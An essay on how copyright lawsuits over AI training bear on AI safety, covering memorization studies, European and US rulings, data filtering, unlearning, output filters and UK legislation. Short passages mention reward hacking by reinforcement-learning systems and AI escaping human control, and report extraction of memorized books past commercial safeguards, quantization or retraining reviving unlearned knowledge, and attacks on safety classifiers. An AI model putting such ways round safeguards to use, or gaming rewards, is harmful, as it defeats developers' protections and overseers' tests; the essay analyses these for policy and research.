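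Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books from the pirated Books3 collection on 14 models that anyone can download. They counted a passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as memorized if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing the book with exactly those tokens. This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because the chance of producing a whole passage is the product of the chances for each token. A model with a 90% chance of getting each token right will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup>). In books published after a model's training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the test.

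Most of the models memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. It shows the share of each book that the model could reproduce in pieces, at three levels of reliability.

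| Model | Book | At least a 1% chance | At least a 10% chance | At least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These results cause problems for both sides in court. Developers can't call memorization a rare fault if a model has memorized an entire novel. It is also hard for authors to bring a class action over memorization if the model has memorized one member's book but almost none of another's.

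Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether memorized text could still be extracted despite these safeguards. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two novels that are out of copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

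The team used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The figures still matter because nobody in *Bartz v. Anthropic* alleged infringing output, and future plaintiffs will probably look harder for it.

### Does a trained model contain a copy?

If a model is a copy of the books or songs it memorized, its developer might infringe copyright by storing or offering it in a country with strict laws, even if it was trained legally elsewhere. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich issued rulings that seem to conflict on whether a model is such a copy.

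In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. ChatGPT had supplied them in answer to simple questions, such as what a named song's chorus was. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by coincidence. They held that the model's weights contained the lyrics, even though GEMA could not identify which numbers stored them. The court ruled that both the memorization and the answers infringed copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reported. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court saw no need to consult the EU's top court because it thought the European exception for text and data mining clearly did not apply.

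The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers dealing in an infringing copy, and argued that Stability AI had imported one. The judge rejected this claim, ruling that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy, as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

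The courts disagree less about the law than these results suggest, because they considered different facts. GEMA argued that the model contained the lyrics and showed it reproducing them. Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out. Getty argued that the model counted as an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have been illegal. Image generators can memorize pictures, however. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) tested an early version of Stable Diffusion for 350,000 of the most duplicated images in its training data and recovered about 100.

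Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Getty received permission to appeal the same month, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2025), and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The main question in Getty's appeal is whether an "infringing copy" has to contain an actual copy. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable in Britain for a model that had memorized nothing, and reducing memorization would no longer protect the developer.

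The Munich judges went further on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the song generator Suno over six compositions. GEMA had given Suno only the lyrics, title and style of each song, and Suno returned recognisable melodies. According to Conventus Law, the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but still contains the song. It also held that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), by the campaign group Open Future, had interpreted the earlier ruling as allowing training that doesn't lead to memorization. The Suno judgment, which Suno can appeal, may leave that permission with very little practical effect.

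Critics think the Munich court misunderstood machine learning in its OpenAI ruling. One of them argues in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, published by Wolters Kluwer, that memorization is not reproduction in the legal sense. The EU's top court may not settle the argument soon. In his opinion, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised it not to answer a Hungarian court's questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the disputed articles. He added that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences. The judges, who are free to ignore his advice, were still deliberating after he gave it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

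American courts will probably find a copy in a model only if it is straightforward to get the work out, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Lemley and Cooper consider this unsatisfying as policy but likely under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients when they wrote the paper. Suno might have done better under this test, since GEMA had to repeat some prompts up to 176 times to get a match.

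The Munich rule gives developers a reason to reduce how much memorized text their models contain. A rule about ease of extraction could let them keep that text if users can't easily reach it. An incentive to remove material is more useful for safety than an incentive to hide it, because someone who steals a model also gets whatever its developer has hidden in it.

### Choosing the training data

A developer can avoid many copyright problems by training only on text that it has permission to use. This requires a record of where each document came from and on what terms. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public domain text and used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each. These performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with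 a similar amount of computing power. The comparison shows that developers can build a respectable small model this way, but not that they could match today's best models, which need far more data.

A less restrictive policy is to use the open web but leave out sites that opt out of crawling. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without those sites. Leaving them out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made the models worse at biomedical questions. Nobody yet knows whether the gap would grow with larger models, or as more sites opt out.

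The biomedical result could be good or bad for safety. Journals that help a model answer medical questions may also help it answer dangerous ones, but Fan's team did not test this, so any safety benefit from leaving them out is conjecture. Openly licensed text isn't necessarily safer, since the Common Pile, which is made up of such text, also includes biomedical papers.

A model can still learn parts of an excluded source if they appear elsewhere in its training data. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the model reproduced only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. This is good evidence that leaving books out prevents a model from memorizing their distinctive text. But excluding a textbook for safety reasons may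 not keep a model from learning the facts in it, because those facts are likely to appear in many other places.

A developer has to filter training data by subject to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The models also resisted relearning it when trained on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool.

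Of the four methods, filtering the data therefore has the best evidence that it can improve safety. Copyright suits also encourage developers to keep better records, which may help indirectly by making it easier to search the files for dangerous material. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked on both the Common Pile and *Deep Ignorance*, so some people apply the same skills to copyright and safety. Nobody has measured whether developers with careful licensing records also filter more carefully for dangerous material.

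Filters can also remove useful knowledge. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Similarly, a model that knows no virology would be of little use for designing vaccines or spotting dangerous requests.

### Training a model to memorize less

Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so the simplest remedy is to delete duplicates before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found one 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in a standard collection of web pages. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. The method works less well for a famous novel, because people quote different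 parts of it on thousands of otherwise dissimilar pages.

Another method changes what the model learns from each passage. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, Hans and colleagues (2024) left some tokens out of the predictions used for training, so the model never learned exactly what came next at those points and had to guess. In one test, they trained a model on 100 Wikipedia articles, going through the set 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, but none when they left out a quarter of the tokens.

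A rough calculation shows why this works. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right will reproduce a whole 50-token passage about 61% of the time. If it has to guess 12 of those tokens, with a 50% chance of getting each one right, the chance of reproducing the passage falls to 0.5<sup>12</sup> × 0.99<sup>38</sup>, or less than 0.02%.

This calculation also shows why the method does little to remove dangerous knowledge. A model that has to guess the exact wording of a passage may still have learned everything the passage explains. Developers want a model that knows what is in the books but can't recite them. The same training would leave a model able to describe a dangerous procedure in its own words.

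There are two smaller benefits. A model that memorizes less is less likely to repeat somebody's phone number. Removing duplicates can make tests more reliable, since Lee's team found that more than 4% of the test material in standard collections overlapped with the training material.

### Blocking answers that match

An output filter compares a model's answer with a store of protected text, and blocks or changes the answer if too much of it matches. A filter is a quick response to a lawsuit because it doesn't require retraining. Music publishers suing Anthropic secured one in January 2025, when a judge approved a deal in which Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models.

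Filters that block only exact copies are easy to defeat, by accident as well as on purpose. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy, but near-copies still got through. Ahmed and colleagues' results lead to the same conclusion about commercial systems, since whole novels remained in a model that had safeguards against reproducing them.

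Filters can mislead anyone who tests a system only from the outside. GPT-4.1 reproduced just 4% of *Harry Potter* because it refused to continue after the first chapter. That figure measures how well the safeguards worked and is only a minimum for how much the model had memorized. Similarly, when a model refuses a safety tester's question about biological weapons, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability to answer or would answer someone who found a way past the refusal.

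Filtering dangerous content is also harder than filtering lyrics, because the filter must recognise an idea in any wording or language. Developers have had some success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to screen Claude's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The screening cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The screened system refused slightly more harmless requests and needed about 24% more computing power.

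An output filter is useful while the developer controls the system, and most people who want to misuse a chatbot will never get its weights. It offers no protection once someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Copyright suits have made output filters more common, but there is no good evidence that filters built to block song lyrics have improved the ones that block information about weapons.

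### Removing material after training

The surest way to remove a book from a model is to retrain the model without it. This is very expensive for a large model, but regulators have sometimes demanded something similar. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures.

Unlearning is a cheaper alternative to retraining. The developer trains the finished model a little more, so that it performs badly on the unwanted material and as well as before on everything else. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried this on hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wrote multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological, chemical and computer attacks, then used unlearning to reduce one model's score on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's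 score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

After unlearning, a model may score low on a test of the targeted facts but still contain them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be worked out from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second set, so most of that information must still have been in the weights.

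Knowledge hidden by unlearning can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Companies often round a model's numbers to save memory. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models that had kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning had 83% of it after rounding. Unlearning had changed the numbers so little that rounding reversed many of the changes.

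*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising method that needs much more compute. The method first makes a model unlearn something, then trains a new or partly erased model to imitate its answers. In the paper's experiments, which used small models, the second model copied the behaviour but mostly did not acquire the ability that remained hidden in the first. It resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. A developer might use that much compute to remove the ability to help with a biological weapon, but is unlikely to do so for each copyright complaint.

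For some purposes, hiding the material is enough. A person who wants ChatGPT to stop repeating a false story about them may not care whether a trace of it survives in the weights. A court following the Munich rule would care, and so would anyone worried about criminals downloading and retraining a model. If a judge or regulator orders a developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, asking the model about it will not show whether the developer has complied. A tester would need access to the weights to try to bring the knowledge back, as Deeb and Roger did.

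## The argument that lawsuits make AI safer by slowing it

Most of the changes that copyright suits have encouraged in AI models do little to make the models less dangerous, but the suits might improve safety by slowing AI development. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have hoped for this since 2022. An early proposal, made before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was to fund artists' suits over image generators, much as the investor Peter Thiel had secretly funded the suit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. If a court then required licences for training data, developers would have less data and progress would slow.

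A fuller plan in 2023 would have funded creators' copyright suits first, and later perhaps suits under employment, product safety and environmental law. Its supporters thought enforcing existing laws would be quicker than waiting for new ones, which the industry could weaken by lobbying. They also hoped that helping artists would ease the quarrel between people who study AI's present harms and people who fear a future catastrophe.

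The argument has four premises:

1. Lawsuits will restrict training data or raise its cost.
2. Scarcer or more expensive data will slow the developers of the most capable models.
3. Slower development makes AI safer.
4. No side effect of the suits cancels the gain.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 24% chance (0.7<sup>4</sup>).

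### The coal plant analogy

Supporters compare the suits to a campaign against a coal power plant. An environmental group opposes the plant because of its carbon emissions. Local residents oppose it because it would spoil their view, and they notice that the company never got proper planning permission. Moving the plant would satisfy only the residents. Even so, the environmentalists should support the residents' suit, because it would use up the company's money, time and goodwill, and new sites are hard to find. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, has fought one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find.

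The analogy supports the view that a suit can reduce a danger even if the plaintiffs don't care about that danger. But a power company needs permission before it builds, so a dispute over the permit can stop construction. Nobody needs a permit to train a model, and a developer can train several during a copyright case. The Sierra Club also had help from cheap natural gas, which gave power companies another reason to abandon coal, whereas AI developers have no safer product that their investors would like as much.

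### Do the suits restrict data?

No American court has yet ordered the developer of a leading language model to stop training on copyrighted work. The Anthropic settlement made pirating books expensive, but under Judge Alsup's ruling developers can still buy used books and train on them.

A broader order may be getting less likely. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies by May 2026. Some had stalled over which court should hear them, and in others the judge had put off the important questions until after discovery. The New York Times case had more than 1,300 docket entries and still seemed far from a decision. In February, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World had found only seven decisions on AI training among 107 suits worldwide.

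Delay raises the economic cost of a ruling against developers. In early 2023, such a ruling would have hurt a fairly small industry. By 2026, businesses across the country were using the models, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about as much in a year as Sweden's economy produces. A judge could write a plausible fair use opinion for either side, so Wilf-Townsend expects judges to avoid the result that would do the most economic damage. He cites Alsup's narrow ruling as an example. Wilf-Townsend would like the courts to allow training, but he thinks avoiding economic damage is a bad way for them to decide.

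The *Ross* appeal, decided four months after Wilf-Townsend's essay, is a partial test of his theory. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross told the appeals court that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. The court ruled against Ross anyway. But Ross had closed its platform in 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), so the ruling threatened nobody's current investment. A decision by Judge Stein that OpenAI's training was illegal would be much better evidence against the theory.

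Delay can also restrain companies. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of firms that might use AI in health care but hold back because they don't know who would be liable for mistakes. This uncertainty slows the use of models more than their development, although lost sales would eventually leave less money for training.

Stein could also restrict how ChatGPT uses web pages in its answers, rather than how its models are trained. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation told him that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A ruling like that would change how ChatGPT answers questions about the news without affecting what the next model is trained on.

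Experts disagree about how much it would matter if OpenAI lost on training. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that having to pay for licences "could affect, delay, or restrict" AI development. Supporters of a slowdown hope for exactly that, though the association has an obvious reason to exaggerate. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. But the copyright scholar Justin Hughes, quoted in LMU Newsroom's *AI Firms Face Growing List of Lawsuits*, calls the idea that copyright could halt generative AI "totally false". Plagiarism Today's *Why Copyright Won’t Kill AI* (2024) takes a position in between. It expects a defeat to make AI more expensive and less useful, and suggests that a few deals with large websites could supply all the text developers need.

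### How far a licensing bill would set a developer back

The leading developers have grown quickly during the litigation. Wilf-Townsend reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, the yearly total its current sales would produce, rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025 and to nearly $20 billion in the next three months. In the first months of 2026, the docket in the Times case grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266. The models improved too. In September 2026 the US Justice Department told Stein that the models were helping researchers make major breakthroughs, citing an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry.

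This growth doesn't prove that the suits had no effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If the suits had slowed progress by a tenth since the Authors Guild sued OpenAI 39 months ago, today's models would be about as good as the ones we would otherwise have had four months ago. That difference would be too small to see in revenue figures.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours a broad fair use defence, cites an estimate that the cost of training leading models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a developer that spends a share *s* of its training budget on licences would be set back by roughly ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln 2.4 years.

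| Share of training budget lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 3 months |
| 50% | 9½ months |
| 90% | 2.6 years |

If licences take the same share every year, the developer stays this far behind its old schedule. The calculation overstates the delays because it assumes that the developer can't raise more money. It also assumes that budgets will keep growing this fast, and if their growth slows, each delay will be longer.

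Settling the New York litigation at the *Bartz* rate would cost about $33.6 billion, roughly 5% of what the four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. If their training budgets roughly track that investment, sharing the cost would delay them by about three weeks. OpenAI would find it much harder to pay alone, though Microsoft is also a defendant.

The foundation worries about far larger sums. It calculates that the Times's claims could reach $2.4 trillion, and that a suit over 12 million images could cost Stability AI $1.8 trillion. Both totals are based on the maximum award for every work, but Anthropic paid about 2% of the maximum. At the same rate Stability would owe $37 billion, which would still ruin it. Very large awards would therefore be most likely to destroy weaker companies, whose researchers could then join the strongest ones.

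A court order that took away training data could harm a developer more than having to pay, because money might not replace the missing text. Sceptics reply that developers would switch to synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates for training. Their favourite example is the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from games between human experts, but its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger.

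The Go example is less helpful than it looks, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Computers can also check answers in much of mathematics and programming, but no program can reliably judge whether a biography is accurate or a novel is any good. Losing copyrighted text should therefore slow a model's progress in writing more than in programming, which is the more useful skill for a cyberattack. Developers would have needed substitutes for that text anyway. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, cite a forecast that developers will run out of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

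The substitute could also be more dangerous. A model that learns to predict human writing mostly imitates people. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns whichever ones earn a reward, so it needs less human writing but may earn the reward in ways its designers never intended. Some people who discussed the 2022 proposal feared that restricting text would push developers towards this method. Developers already use both methods together, so a lawsuit could only change the balance between them.

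### Is slower development safer?

Extra time gives researchers a chance to learn how to control more capable systems before anyone builds them. Testers can develop better tests, and governments can hire experts and pass laws. The argument is strong if AI systems' abilities are growing faster than the methods for controlling them.

A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time. A three-week delay is long enough to run more tests on a finished model but not to pass a law. A delay caused by licensing costs might reduce testing, because a company that is short of money and behind schedule has more reason to hurry its release. Some safety research needs the most capable models, so a delay would slow that research too. If chips kept improving while a court order kept companies from using training data, a successful appeal could lead to a sudden jump in AI abilities, which would leave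 everyone less time to adapt.

Delay also postpones whatever good the models would do, such as finding new medicines. How this loss compares with the danger depends on numbers that are largely guesses. Suppose a three-month delay lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average. About 15 million people die every three months, so if AI would have prevented about one in nineteen of those deaths, the delay would lose as many lives as it saved. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay, while someone who thinks delay has no effect on extinction would accept none.

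### Moving abroad

Hwang and Levine name Japan, Singapore and Israel among the countries that have changed their copyright laws to allow AI training. The law that applies usually depends on where training takes place, so a developer could keep its offices in California and train its models in Japan. It would still face American suits over any answers that copied protected work, but not over the training.

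Moving abroad would be slow and expensive for the largest developers. Hwang and Levine estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputers, and they argue that copyright suits could waste this advantage. That share is also a reason to doubt that the companies would leave. If they did, the move might delay them by a few months, but that would not make up for American officials having less power to inspect or stop the training.

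### The China argument

The industry's main objection is that slowing American developers would let China overtake them. OpenAI urged the US government to "avoid forfeiting our AI lead" by preserving its models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, as quoted in PC Gamer's *If you don't let us scrape copyrighted content we will lose out*. Hwang and Levine make the case at greater length, calling the suits an "existential threat" to American AI companies. They describe how the Chinese government helps its own developers by collecting public data and setting up exchanges where companies can get it.

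China's 2023 guidelines require developers of AI models for the Chinese public to respect intellectual property, but they exempt models for research and industry. DeepSeek has acknowledged training one of its models on books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Hwang and Levine think this technically broke Chinese law, and conclude that the government cares more about the political content of models' output than about copyright. But Anthropic and Meta used pirate libraries too, so DeepSeek gains an advantage only if American courts make its competitors stop or pay. The *Bartz* settlement has at least begun to do that.

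The US government has adopted the argument. In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, asked President Trump to have the Justice Department oppose large copyright class actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). On 1 September 2026 the department filed a statement supporting OpenAI on fair use. *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the filing as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. We can't tell whether the group's request influenced the filing.

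In its statement, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department warns that rules that make it much harder to build an American AI industry threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. It takes no position on whether developers could afford or arrange licences, but expects that paying for them would at least put American companies at a disadvantage, and warns that only the largest companies might be able to pay. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department also called market dilution, the theory that best fits the authors' fear of being replaced, "deeply flawed". Suits that some people hoped would restrain developers have therefore helped bring the government in on the developers' side.

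The China argument and the slowdown argument both depend on the suits having a large effect on American developers. If a licensing bill delays them by three weeks, China gains at most three weeks, and the suits are neither an existential threat nor much help to safety. Supporters of a slowdown can't dismiss the China argument by saying the suits have little effect, because that would undermine their own argument.

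If the effect is large, whether it makes the world more dangerous depends on how developers respond to a closer race. American companies might cut back on testing to stay ahead, and if a Chinese company took the lead, American law could do little about its safety practices. But companies that are behind learn a good deal from the leaders, so Chinese developers might slow down as well. The China argument is strong against a slowdown in only one country but much weaker against an international agreement, which a copyright suit can't produce.

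### What happens when the creators get paid

Some people who want AI development to stop have a different objection. They argue that most creators might be satisfied with fair royalties or a public scheme that replaced their lost income, and that either would end the dispute without reducing the danger. In the coal plant analogy, the company would pay the residents for their lost view and build the plant where it had planned to.

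Supporters of the suits reply that many artists want to be asked for their consent, not just paid. This is true of some plaintiffs, including the *Bartz* class members who wanted Anthropic to delete its models. If the court gives her that right, an artist who refuses to sell can keep her own work out of a model, but she can't stop a developer from buying someone else's.

The evidence so far mostly supports the objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks the suits are probably a "scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations", and notes that developers are buying as many licences as they can to avoid further suits. *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025), a journal article, contrasts slow courts with fast licensing deals. Licences can also give publishers an interest in the developer's success, as the Clearview settlement did for its class, especially if the payments rise with revenue.

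Critics also object to safety campaigners paying for such suits. Some fear that sympathetic employees at AI developers would stop trusting campaigners who funded suits just to cause trouble. Others think it dishonest to seek a ban indirectly and would prefer to campaign for one openly. Supporters answer that years of friendly relations did not slow developers down, and that artists who enforce their rights are not being dishonest, whoever pays their lawyers.

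Critics also said in 2023 that the cases would take too long, since developers could appeal until the law no longer mattered. They were right about the New York litigation, which still has no fair use ruling after more than three years, but *Bartz* produced a settlement in about a year. Supporters point out that the alternatives are also slow. Governments began discussing international control of nuclear weapons in 1946 but did not have a non-proliferation treaty until 1968.

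### How to recognise a real slowdown

Industry warnings are weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies that want a favourable ruling have a reason to predict disaster. High licence fees show only that data has become more expensive. Several other findings would be more convincing:

- Internal records show a leading developer postponing or shrinking a training run because it couldn't get enough text lawfully. Discovery could produce such records, as it did when Meta was deciding whether to use a pirate library.
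- Models improve more slowly at fiction and journalism than at mathematics and programming, and the gap widens after a ruling against developers.
- Developers with plenty of data from their own users pull ahead of equally rich competitors that have to buy theirs.
- Developers extend their safety testing because training is late. This would also be evidence that the delay had made a model safer.

Judge Stein's decision will be a good chance to look for these effects, whichever side wins. If OpenAI loses on training, American developers might fall behind schedule while developers in countries with looser copyright laws do not. If OpenAI wins and developers then start larger training runs on text they had been avoiding, the suits were probably slowing them down. If nothing changes after a win, the threat of losing probably wasn't slowing them much.

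## How the copyright dispute affected safety legislation

Even if copyright suits barely slow developers, the dispute behind them could hinder AI safety laws by taking up legislators' time, or help them by creating alliances. Something like both happened in 2025. British ministers added copyright to a planned AI safety bill and have passed neither part. In the United States, a senator who wanted to protect musicians and children helped defeat a ban on state AI laws, including safety laws.

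### Britain's missing safety bill

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers planned a short bill that would have made those companies hand over their models for testing. The government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, already tested models, but only when developers agreed. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the following year.

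A month later the government began a separate consultation on copyright. It preferred to let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. The creative industries strongly opposed this, and their allies in the House of Lords contested it through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other matters, such as digital identity. Baroness Kidron, a film director who also campaigns for children's safety online, proposed amendments that would have made developers disclose which copyrighted works they used. The House of Commons removed them, and in May and June 2025 the Lords repeatedly added new versions. According to Lewis Silkin, the government got the bill through by promising a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

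As that fight was ending, the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering both AI safety and copyright, and that it was at least a year away. Merging the two made some political sense because the Lords had just held up one government bill over copyright and would probably have tried to amend a bill on AI testing too. But the testing proposal, which affected a handful of companies, now had to wait for a settlement between the technology industry and writers, singers and photographers.

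The dispute remained unsettled after the consultation, which drew more than 11,500 responses. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option and would keep consulting with no end date, which postponed the comprehensive bill again.

### Copyright or Washington?

The copyright dispute can't explain the safety bill's initial delay. In February 2025, three months before the argument in the Lords reached its height, the Guardian reported that ministers had already put the bill off because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation, and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

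Events since March 2026 also support this explanation. If copyright had been the main obstacle, ministers could have returned to the short bill once they gave up on a quick copyright settlement. They had plenty of encouragement, since by September more than 70 members of the two houses had asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities and might escape human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

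In November a committee of MPs made a more modest case in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety. For example, the state has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, and incident reporting is not compulsory. The short bill would have closed at least the gap on access to models.

The government still has no such bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check developers' safety work. He also promised a cyber security bill, but announced no law on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making independent testing before release a legal duty. He feared that Britain could lose access to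 the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Officials also worry that if a new regulator is created, the AI Security Institute could lose the early access that American companies now give it voluntarily.

This fear has some basis. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The figures suggest that companies respond to regulation, but they don't show how companies would respond to a testing law.

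According to the same article, the government added a clause to its proposals for the cyber security bill in October. The clause would let ministers inspect AI companies and require tests if an essential service, such as an energy company, relied on their models. This is narrower than the original plan because it depends on who uses a model, not on how capable the model is. But ministers were able to propose testing powers without settling copyright first.

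Copyright therefore probably added to a delay that had other causes. Ministers have gone 29 months without introducing the safety bill, and they spent about nine of those months, from June 2025 to March 2026, waiting for the copyright report. Nine months is a reasonable upper limit for the delay caused by tying the bill to copyright alone, but the true figure could be zero, since ministers were worried about Washington throughout.

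### Copyright as a reason not to legislate

In autumn 2026, at an event during the Labour Party's conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the necessary data centres and electricity, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

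The government's March report partly supports Narayan. It concluded that several stages of developing and using a model are likely to infringe copyright if a company carries them out in Britain without permission. But John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer may train in Britain on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses anything else, it will probably face a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

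Even if Narayan were right about copyright, copyright rules would be a poor substitute for a safety law. A company can train a model in the United States and sell access to it in Britain, as the leading developers already do. The committee of MPs pointed out that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models, so a rule that only discourages training in Britain would leave most of the danger unaddressed.

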